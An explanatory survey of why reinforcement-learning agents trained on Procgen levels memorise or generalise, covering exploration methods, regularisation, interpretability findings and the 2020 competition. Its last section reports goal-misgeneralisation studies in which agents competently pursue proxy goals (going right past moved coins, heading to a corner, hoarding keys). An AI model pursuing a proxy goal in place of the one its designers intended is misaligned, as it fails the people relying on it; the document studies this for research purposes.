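The agent solved 85% of its training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. It could detect walls by trying to move and checking whether the spot moved. In a training maze, it could use this information to work out which of the 128 mazes it was in and then follow the memorised route. Each attempted move either succeeds or is blocked, so seven well-chosen moves could in principle be enough to tell 128 mazes apart ($2^7 = 128$).

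Hiding distracting details helps in games where the colours vary but the right behaviour stays the same. In a maze, the right route depends on the walls, so any agent with enough information to solve a maze also has enough to recognise that particular maze. Zisselman and colleagues conclude that making an agent ignore irrelevant features can't solve this kind of game on its own.

### Agents trained to explore

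They looked for a behaviour that would be harder to memorise than the route to the cheese, and tried exploration. Their exploring agent gets no reward from the game. At each step, it earns

$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k\text{-NN}} \rVert,$$

where $s_t$ is a shrunken version of the current picture and $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th most similar picture from earlier in the episode (they used $k = 2$). The reward is high when the agent is somewhere unlike anywhere it has been. In Maze, the agent learned to visit every reachable square and to avoid the cheese, because eating it ends the episode.

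Zisselman and colleagues measured the gap as a percentage of the training score. With 200 training levels, they report the following:

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The exploring agents had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja. The 1.7% gap for Maze may be too low, though. Another table in the same paper, which compares values of $k$, gives a gap of 7.7% for $k = 2$ and between 12.7% and 19.7% for other values. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

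The two columns also treat partial success differently. An agent that explores most of a maze gets most of the exploration reward, whereas an agent that almost reaches the cheese gets nothing. The exploring agent earned over 90% of the best possible exploration score in Maze but covered the whole maze in only about 70% of cases, so an all-or-nothing measure of exploration might have shown a larger gap. Even so, the exploration gap of 19.7% is only about half the other gap of 38.8%, so exploration probably does transfer better.

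Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration generalises because it doesn't depend on where the rewards are. If two training mazes have the same walls but the cheese is in different places, the agent needs a different route in each but should explore both in the same way. The researchers leave open whether exploration is also less sensitive to differences in the walls. There is good reason to think it is in loop-free mazes, because the same wall-following rule works in all of them. Zisselman and colleagues used a wall-following program to calculate the best possible exploration score.

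### ExpGen

Exploring a maze is useful only if the agent eventually goes to the cheese. ExpGen (Explore to Generalize) therefore combines the exploring agent with ten PPO networks trained on the game's reward. At each step, every network picks an action. If enough of them pick the same one (six of the ten in Maze), the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the exploring agent takes over for a small, random number of steps. The random length prevents a loop in which the explorer moves the mouse to the next square and the networks immediately move it back.

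These are the mean scores out of 10 after training on 200 levels, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Maze, training | Maze, unseen | Heist, training | Heist, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Ten networks, random actions when they disagree | 9.3 | 6.2 | not reported | not reported |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 7.4 |

ExpGen solved 83% of unseen mazes, against 66% for LEEP, the previous best. The improvement is larger than it looks, because an agent that can't see the screen solves about half of these mazes. If that blind agent's score is set to 0% and a perfect score to 100%, PPO scores 12%, LEEP 32% and ExpGen 66%. When random actions replaced ExpGen's exploring agent, it solved only 62% of the mazes, so most of its improvement over PPO comes from exploring competently.

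ExpGen used the same 200 training levels as PPO, and the PPO networks inside it were trained in the ordinary way, yet it produced a much better policy in Maze and reduced the gap from 3.5 to 1.3. Much of PPO's gap there must therefore come from how the agent acts when it is unsure.

This doesn't hold in every game. In Plunder and Leaper, ExpGen did slightly worse than PPO on average, and in BigFish it scored 6.0, against 18.5 for a method that trains the agent to ignore irrelevant features. Combining the two methods gave the best overall results. In Dodgeball, no method scored above 4.2 out of a possible 19. Zisselman and colleagues also tuned the required level of agreement separately for each game. In five games they set it to one network, so any proposed action counted as agreed and the explorer was almost never used.

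Maze and Heist suit ExpGen well because nothing in either game can kill the player, so a wrong turn only wastes time. Exploring is much less attractive when a single mistake ends the episode or damages a real robot. Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding networks that estimate how bad each action would be, so the agent could rule out dangerous actions before exploring.

### Exploration during training

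An agent can also prepare for new levels by exploring more while it trains. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this in a 5×5 grid, using an agent with no neural network. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach another along the same edge. In the test, it starts in a third corner. The agent stores a separate value for each square and action, so it learns nothing about squares it doesn't visit.

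One version of the agent mostly took the best action it knew and occasionally a random one. The other favoured actions it had seldom tried. Both quickly found the best route in training. From the new starting corner, the second version reliably found the best route, while the first did much worse and varied widely between runs. The first had soon settled on the route along the edge in training and rarely visited the rest of the grid. The test changes only the starting position, so it doesn't measure performance on new layouts. But agents often stray from their usual route in a new level, and practice at getting back helps. Jiang and colleagues built a larger method on the same principle and report that it improved results on Procgen.

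Exploration also seems to help agents that learn by imitation. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people demonstrate 200 levels in Maze and Heist while seeing only their immediate surroundings. Agents trained on these demonstrations did better on unseen levels than agents trained by people who had seen the whole level, though both groups of agents saw the whole level themselves. People who can see the whole maze go straight to the cheese and demonstrate only one route, whereas people with a limited view have to search, which the agent can copy in any maze.

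The researchers also proved a bound on the imitator's error in which one term grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $m$ is the number of demonstrated levels and $I$ measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour depends on information about the particular level. Halving $I$ reduces this term as much as doubling the number of levels. Another term accounts for any mistakes the demonstrator makes because of the blindfold. In Maze this second term can be small because a slow route to the cheese earns the same reward as a fast one. The bound is the clearest link between the statistical argument and the experiments on exploration, since an agent needs fewer levels when the behaviour it learns depends less on the details of each one.

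### What changes inside the network

Test scores show that agents trained on more levels generalise better. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked for a corresponding change inside the network. They trained a network with five convolutional layers on endless CoinRun levels until it failed only about one level in 200. They then traced which parts of a hidden layer raised or lowered the network's prediction of success, and grouped these into a small number of features. They found features in the third layer that responded to recognisable objects such as coins, saws and enemies.

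To check that the network used these features, the researchers edited its weights to remove the one for saws. Deaths by saw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they made the saws invisible instead, saws killed the unedited agent in 32.2% of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

Hilton and colleagues then proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features a person can interpret tend to arise if, and only if, the training levels vary enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features were about objects. If the levels vary little, training does not push the network to develop a general coin detector, because it can use any detail that happens to work in those levels.

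They tested this by training two networks on each of seven training set sizes. Two researchers then rated eight features in each network by whether they consistently picked out the same objects and affected the prediction in a sensible way. The percentages below are averages over the two networks, and for the ratings over both researchers as well:

| Training levels | Training levels completed | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
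|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 99.8 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 99.6 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

Training scores barely change down the table, but the share of interpretable features and the score on unseen levels both rise sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. In a network trained on 100 levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects. The network's predicted chance of success rose smoothly throughout the level, which suggests it had memorised how many steps remained.

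The ratings are subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, the two researchers gave 53% and 9%. They rated the networks without being told the number of levels, but could sometimes guess it from how smoothly the prediction rose. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", which seems fair. The upward trend is too large to be an artefact of a few ratings, but it shows only that interpretability and generalisation rise together as levels are added, not that either causes the other.

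Later work has used the same approach without testing the hypothesis. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a study of an agent in Heist, also used a network with five convolutional layers, but trained it on unlimited levels because it failed to learn the game from 200 to 500 levels. A proper test would compare networks trained on different numbers of levels in several games, with ratings by people who can't guess which network is which. It would also help to vary one property at a time, such as the coin's appearance, and see whether interpretable features for that property develop.

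Even a clear coin detector doesn't show what the agent is pursuing. Hilton and colleagues point out that every CoinRun level ends with a long wall as well as a coin. Suppose the predicted chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same prediction in every level the generator can make, so training on more levels can't determine which one the network learns.

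## What narrows the gap when the number of levels is fixed?

A CoinRun level takes almost no compute to generate, but a new level can take a lot of work to produce if it is a scanned building or a hand-made puzzle. Researchers therefore also look for changes to the training method that raise scores on unseen levels without adding training levels. Cobbe and colleagues compared several such changes using 500 CoinRun training levels. Without any of them, the deeper network had a gap of 19 percentage points.

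### Regularisation on 500 levels of CoinRun

Regularisation techniques make it harder for a network to fit accidental details of its training data. Cobbe and colleagues tested four that are common in image recognition.

An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss that training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + w\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The best setting was $w = 10^{-4}$. The penalty favours features that work in many levels, without targeting any particular cue. A linear example by Song and colleagues, in which the agent sees each state in both a shared encoding and a level-specific one, shows why. If the agent trains on $n$ levels whose specific encodings don't overlap, it needs only one set of weights to use the shared encoding, but a separate set for each level to use the specific ones. The smallest weights that still give the right action everywhere draw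 $1/(n+1)$ of that action from the level-specific encoding, which is half with one level and 0.2% with 500. Backgrounds in real games overlap and deep networks aren't linear, so the true share is probably much larger.

Dropout sets randomly chosen units in the network to zero during training, so the network can't depend on a single unit that recognises, say, one level's background. It worked best with a dropout probability of 10%, and narrowed the gap less than the L2 penalty did.

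Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using their mean and spread over the current batch of images. The same image produces slightly different outputs depending on the rest of the batch, so the network has more difficulty memorising it exactly.

The fourth technique, image augmentation, changes the images the agent sees. Cobbe and colleagues covered several rectangles in each observation with random colours. If an agent recognises a level by one patch of scenery, that patch will often be covered, so the agent has to use something else.

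All four techniques improved generalisation. Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty gave only slightly better test scores than using one of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that this is because the techniques address similar causes of poor generalisation, which seems plausible, since they all make it harder for the agent to match an exact picture to an action.

Moulin and colleagues more recently replaced the fixed weight penalty with a learned one. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents, measured each agent's score on unseen levels, and trained a second network to predict that score from statistics of the agent's weights, such as their mean and variance. They then added the predicted score to PPO's loss, and report that the resulting agents generalised better than ordinary PPO agents. The learned penalty can reflect whatever pattern of weights goes with good generalisation,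 whereas L2 simply penalises large weights. But the method requires first training thousands of agents and testing them on hundreds of extra levels, so it is unattractive when levels are scarce.

### Random actions

Cobbe and colleagues got larger improvements by adding randomness to the agent's behaviour. In one experiment, the game replaced the agent's choice with a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In another, they increased PPO's entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable behaviour equal to

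$$k_H \cdot \Big(-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)\Big).$$

The ordinary agent already had a small entropy bonus, with $k_H = 0.01$. Both methods helped about equally, and more than any of the four regularisers. They did not combine well with the regularisers, and Cobbe and colleagues could not identify why. The agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with an L2 penalty, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

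Random actions make a memorised sequence of moves useless. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the agent would get through 100 steps without a random action about once in 38,000 attempts. Training for 512 million steps on 500 levels gives it only about 10,000 attempts at each level.

This result seems to conflict with the maze experiments by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, where sticky actions did little to prevent memorisation. Differences between the games probably explain much of the conflict. A small drift in a maze corridor rarely changes the right move. In CoinRun, a player who jumps slightly late meets the next enemy at a different point in its path and may need a different action. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit to vary between games and to be smaller in games that are already very random.

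### What a larger network is worth in levels

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare across studies, because a point is easier to gain at 70% than at 97%. A more useful measure is the number of levels that would give the same test score without the change. For the switch from the small CoinRun network to the deeper one, the published scores allow this calculation, with interpolation between training set sizes:

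| Levels for the deeper network | Score on unseen levels | Levels the small network needs for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.6% | about 100 |
| 500 | 80.3% | about 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | about 9,000 |
| 2,000 | 90.9% | more than an unlimited supply |

With 500 training levels, using the deeper network helps about as much as adding 4,500 levels, but with 100 it doesn't help at all. A better network therefore can't make up for a training set that is much too small.

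The regularisers' gains can't be converted into extra levels as precisely, because Cobbe and colleagues show the scores only in graphs. But the deeper network's scores at different numbers of levels allow an estimate. With 500 levels, a technique that raised the network's score from 80% to 85% would help about as much as adding 500 levels, and one that raised it to 91% would help about as much as adding 1,500.

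An even larger network generalised better still. It had five residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) instead of three, and twice as many channels per layer. Increasing the size further brought smaller gains and made training much slower.

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the comparison on all sixteen Procgen games, with 500 hard levels each. They used the small network and three versions of the deeper one, with one, two and four times the usual number of channels. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of weights. Larger networks learned faster and scored better on unseen levels, though the gains were much larger in some games than in others. The small network almost completely failed to train, so its low test scores in Procgen are mainly due to a failure to learn. In CoinRun, by contrast, it learned its training levels but failed to generalise from them.

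In these experiments, the benefit of a larger network outweighed any harm from extra memorisation, which is the usual worry about larger networks. One possible reason is that a larger network learns general features sooner, before it has had much practice on each level, but Cobbe and colleagues didn't test this.

### Separate networks for policy and value

PPO also trains a value function, which predicts the return from the current state, and uses this prediction to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The policy and the value function often share most of one network to save computation.

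Sharing layers between the policy and the value function can cause overfitting because the two need different information. Suppose two CoinRun levels look alike at the start, with a saw just ahead, so the right action in both is to jump. If the coin is 100 steps away in one level and 400 in the other, a reward of 10 discounted at 0.999 per step is worth 9.0 in the first and 6.7 in the second. The coin is off the screen in both, so the network can predict these values only by recognising the level, perhaps from its background. Training the value function then teaches the shared layers to detect backgrounds, and the policy can come to depend on those features. This fits the finding by Hilton and colleagues that a network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained.

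IDAAC, which Raileanu and Fergus introduced in 2021, uses separate networks for the policy and the value function, so the value network can memorise whatever it needs without passing those features to the policy. IDAAC easily beat ExpGen in BigFish in the comparison by Zisselman and colleagues.

### Why invariance helps in BigFish but hardly in Maze

IDAAC and image augmentation are both meant to make the policy invariant, so that it acts the same way when something irrelevant changes. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. An agent that ignores the background and the look of the fish has to rely on their sizes and positions, and one simple rule based on these works in every level.

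In Maze, the agent can't ignore the walls, and the experiment with invisible walls showed that information about them is enough to recognise a training maze.

Augmentation can also remove or falsify useful information. In the 3×3 maze from the start of this report, a rectangle over the wall between D and G would hide whether the mouse should go left or right at E. Flipping the picture horizontally turns a correct move to the left into an incorrect one, unless the experimenter also swaps the left and right actions. In Heist, the locks come in three colours and each needs a key of the same colour, so an agent trained to ignore colour couldn't tell which key to fetch.

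The difference between these games also appears with methods unrelated to invariance. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes a method that makes value estimates more stable. The method improved test scores substantially in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot but much less in Chaser, Heist and Maze. The paper attributes this to sparse rewards and long routes in the second group. That fits Heist and Maze, but Chaser gives the player a small reward for each of the many orbs in a level. All three games do have layouts built from random mazes. Layout may therefore matter more than reward here, though six games are too few to separate the two explanations.

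### The 2020 Procgen competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested many of these techniques under one set of rules. It ran at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and drew 545 registered participants and 4,805 submissions. Teams submitted code instead of trained agents, and the organisers ran the training. They also built four new games that participants never saw, so a team couldn't design its method around the sixteen known games.

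In the final, the ten best teams trained on each of the twenty games for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one graphics processor. The generalisation track allowed 200 levels per game and tested agents on 1,000 randomly drawn ones. The sample-efficiency track allowed unlimited levels. The score was the mean normalised return over all twenty games, in the best of three trials. These are the results for six of the teams and the organisers' PPO baseline:

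| Rank with 200 levels | Team | Base algorithm | Score, 200 levels | Score, unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRI | PPG | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| 2 | MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| 4 | ttom | PPO | 0.494 | 0.639 |
| 5 | Gamma | PPG | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| 8 | Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| 10 | three_thirds | Reactor and SAC | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| – | Baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

Nine of the ten teams did better with 200 levels than the baseline did with an unlimited supply, and the tenth almost exactly matched it. But training lasted only 8 million steps, which is short for Procgen, and the baseline had not learned much by then, so much of the improvement must come from faster learning.

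Comparing the two tracks partly separates faster learning from better generalisation. With 200 levels, TRI and MSRL each reached 79% of their score with unlimited levels, compared with 54% for the baseline and 53% for three_thirds. So three_thirds sped up training without improving generalisation from few levels. These ratios are approximate, because teams could enter different code in each track.

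TRI's win seems to be weak evidence for separating policy and value. TRI's algorithm, phasic policy gradient (PPG), extends PPO by training the two partly in separate phases. However, TRI used a single-network version and kept training the value function during the policy phase, so it separated them less than PPG normally does. The competition report says that the top two teams in the generalisation track both used PPG, but its own ranking puts the other PPG team fifth, behind two teams that used PPO.

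MSRL came second with ordinary PPO, an L2 penalty, a larger network and a thorough search for good settings. It found no benefit from augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout, all of which had helped in CoinRun. Some other teams also found that augmentation added little once they had tuned everything else. This suggests that gains over a poorly tuned baseline can shrink when the baseline improves. Augmentation did help TRI, which tried flips, rotations, colour changes and random shifts of the whole image. The shifts, which leave directions and layout intact, worked most consistently.

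Wider networks helped several teams, and one of them, ttom, reported a drastic improvement from doubling the channels. But another team, zero, got better results from a redesigned network with a quarter of the usual number of weights, so design matters as well as size.

Gamma improved its scores without further training, by changing how the finished agent picked its actions. Always taking the most probable action left the agent stuck whenever a wrong move led back to the same picture. Sampling from the policy's probabilities made it too erratic, and it often died early. Gamma settled on a compromise that raises each probability to a power and rescales the results:

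$$\pi_\tau(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b|s)^{1/\tau}}, \qquad \tau < 1.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, for example, action probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The agent mostly takes its preferred action but can still get away from a wall if it gets stuck. Gamma reports that this helped in every game.

### Procgen scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 Q-learning method that did well in BigFish has the clearest recent result under the standard easy protocol, in which agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps and are tested on unseen levels. Its mean normalised test score over the suite is 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the PPO agent in the original Procgen paper. Both scores are well below the roughly 1 that a perfect player would get.

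TRI's 0.61 from 2020 is higher, although its agents trained for a third as many steps. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the competition included four extra games, counted the best of three trials and rewarded months of tuning. Still, the competition's rules were hardly easier for PPO, which scored only 0.20 there. An improvement over the published PPO score is therefore weak evidence of progress since 2020.

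World models are another way to get more from a fixed set of levels. A world model is a network that learns to predict the next picture and reward from recent pictures and actions, so an agent can practise inside its predictions. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained one offline, meaning only from recorded play. For each of seven Procgen games, they used a million steps recorded on 200 levels by expert, mediocre and random players. Their agent, IMAC, practised only in episodes generated by the world model, and more often repeated those it could still learn from.

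These are its mean returns on unseen levels, next to those of behaviour cloning (which simply imitates the recorded actions) and a world model without the selection of episodes:

| Game | Behaviour cloning | World model, random episodes | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Ninja | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Jumper | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Maze | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
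| Heist | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The world model alone barely beat imitation in most games, so most of IMAC's improvement came from selecting episodes. Each imagined episode started from a recorded picture and lasted at most 22 steps in the random version, so this kind of world model does not generate complete new levels.

IMAC beat every offline method in the comparison, but its scores are low in absolute terms. Güzel and colleagues report a 35% improvement in Maze over the best offline method without a world model. The improvement in their table is 25%, since IMAC scored 5.4 and Decision Transformer scored 4.32. An agent that can't see the screen scores about 5 in Maze on the easy setting. If the test levels were easy, as the use of 200 training levels suggests, IMAC's score is only 8% of the way from that agent's score to a perfect one. PPO scored 5.6 in Maze in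 the experiments by Zisselman and colleagues, but it could play the game itself for millions of steps, while IMAC had to learn from recordings, some of them made by PPO agents trained that way.

Other recent papers use Procgen in ways that make their scores even harder to compare. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) compares alternatives to a single shared value function, the best of which achieved 24% higher returns than the baseline. But those returns come from the training levels, half of them easy and half hard, so they don't measure generalisation.

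| Work | Levels per game | Training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | 200 | 8 million steps | 1,000 random levels of 20 games |
| *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* | 200, easy | 25 million steps | unseen levels |
| Güzel and colleagues | 200 | 1 million recorded steps | unseen levels of 7 games |
| *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* | 200, mixed | 25 million steps | the 200 training levels |
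| Moulin and colleagues | 20, CoinRun only | 150,000 steps | 500 unseen levels |

The rule for picking actions also differs. The tests in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* always used the most probable action, but Gamma found in the competition that this rule left its agent stuck.

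## Why can an agent trained on thousands of levels still pursue the wrong goal?

Most of the unseen levels discussed so far came from the same generator as the training levels. In CoinRun, that generator always puts the coin at the far right, so a policy that goes to the coin and a policy that just goes right earn the same return in every level, seen or unseen. Generating more levels doesn't help, because a new seed changes only what the generator varies.

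An agent trained on thousands of levels may still learn a proxy goal, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training but not elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent acts competently in changed levels, but as if it were pursuing the proxy.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, classify levels by whether they can separate two goals. Write $G_R(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $c$ under the true goal $R$, and $G_{R'}(\pi, c)$ for its return under the proxy $R'$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best under the proxy is also best under the true goal:

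$$\arg\max_\pi G_{R'}(\pi, c) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi G_R(\pi, c).$$

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns less than the best possible return under the true goal. If a share $\alpha$ of the generator's levels is distinguishing, $N$ seeds produce $\alpha N$ such levels on average. For example, with $\alpha = 0.02$, 100,000 seeds produce an average of 2,000. In standard CoinRun, $\alpha$ is zero, so adding more seeds never produces a distinguishing level.

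A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this argument. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but call for very different behaviour in some other situation. Then there is a capable agent that performs perfectly in training and pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma shows only that such an agent exists, and experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces one.

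### Moved coins

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun. In earlier experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, only 8,000 levels had been enough to nearly close the generalisation gap. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in a random place that the player could reach. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

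Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal, because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. "Go right" depends on simpler features than reaching the coin does. The agent sees only the area around the player, so the coin stays off screen until near the end of a level. Going right is correct both before and after the coin appears.

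A moved coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that ignores it will still pick it up fairly often. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would collect it. Their own agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found no sign that the coin influenced their agents. They used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, drew training levels from about 100 million seeds, and averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. The failure therefore persisted even with a pool of levels a thousand times as large as the one in the original experiment.

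Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coins had been moved. For comparison, they wrote a script that randomly switches between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. Their paper, *CoinRun*, gives exact success rates.

| Agent | Moved coins collected |
|---|---|
| Script that always goes right | 55.50% |
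| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, without human input | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the script by only 3.6 percentage points. The script does not try to avoid monsters or lava, so an agent that avoided them but ignored coins should also beat it. Armstrong and colleagues give this explanation and support it with recorded episodes. In one, the agent has the coin in plain view behind it but keeps jumping against the end wall.

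The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation, saying that the agent ignored the coin and went to where it had originally been. This describes the behaviour well, but a reader might not guess that such an agent still collects more than half the coins.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Their agent first trains on levels with the coin at the end. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and saves the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compares these steps with those from training and produces two candidate reward functions, which turn out to correspond to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person looks at a typical picture for each function and chooses one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen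 function as its reward. In the version without human input, the agent maximises the average of the two functions.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement, because ACE beat the script by 16.2 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.6. This ratio depends heavily on how poorly the script performs. ACE gained 12.6 points over the standard agent and still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The comparison is also uneven, since ACE practised in levels with moved coins and the standard agent did not. The researchers tested their own method in a single game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result. Generating several possible goals and asking a person to choose is still attractive, because it needs very little human input.

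### How little variation can be enough

If the designer of the training levels already knows which regularity causes the problem, a simpler remedy is to break that regularity in some levels. Langosco and colleagues trained further CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of levels, agents went for moved coins far more reliably, and larger shares helped more.

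The share of training levels where ignoring the coin mattered was probably even smaller. If an agent that ignores coins still picks up about half of the moved ones by accident, it misses out on reward in only about 1% of the training levels. That is still enough, possibly because the agent learns little from ordinary levels once it nearly always succeeds in them, so the levels where it misses the coin provide much of the remaining training signal.

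Shah and colleagues tried small changes in many levels instead of large changes in a few. They spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and the agents then coped with coins anywhere in the level, even though no training level had a coin in the first 80%.

Neither figure is a general rule. In one of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, agents trained on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of those levels to be distinguishing ones.

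### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Procgen's Maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training and in a random place during testing. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The researchers then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at the upper right, between 1 and 16 squares wide. As the region grew, the agents got better at reaching cheese in random places, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because going to the corner of a wide region doesn't guarantee reaching the cheese.

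The CoinRun agents needed less variation, probably because they travel to the right. An agent trained with coins in the last 20% of a level can learn to go right until a coin appears and then get it. The same rule works for a coin in the middle, which the agent also meets on its way right. In a maze, an agent can learn to head for the upper right and then go to the cheese once it is close. That works for every position in the training region but fails when the cheese is at the lower left, because the agent never gets close to it. Generalisation therefore depends on whether the rule that works for the varied positions also works for the rest, and the size of the varied region is only a rough guide to this.

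Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 in their own grid-world mazes, with the cheese in the top left corner. They generated new levels for every round of training, so the supply was unlimited. Agents that had never trained on levels with the cheese elsewhere again went to the corner. The same kind of failure occurred in two other games. In one, the cheese lay on a dish in every training level, and the agents went to the dish when the two were apart.

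### Colour or shape

In the coin and cheese experiments, the agent can rely on a location instead of an object. To rule this out, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. In the test mazes, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. If the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, it was pursuing the wrong goal.

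In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to test whether the agent had learned to look for yellow things, and found a stranger explanation. They first noticed that shrinking the image to 64×64 pixels made the lines invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time, which alone could favour the gem. They therefore built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours. This also cut a training run from 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes.

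Researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their run seed, which also determined the training mazes, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on green went for the green line, and agents relying on red went for the yellow gem. When they tested this idea with a black background, the strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for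 a yellow gem over a red line. The choice of grid is arbitrary and can change with the run seed alone.

Some behaviours appeared in only a few agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experiment with ten training runs would have had about a 2% chance of including that agent.

### Keys and chests

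Langosco and colleagues modified another Procgen game, Heist, so that the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, which give the only reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and the agent could do well by collecting them all. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent then went out of its way to collect the remaining keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it holds, and never opened the remaining chests.

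The agent had never received a reward for collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to collect them because this goal offers more frequent feedback than opening chests, and the two goals are correlated in training.

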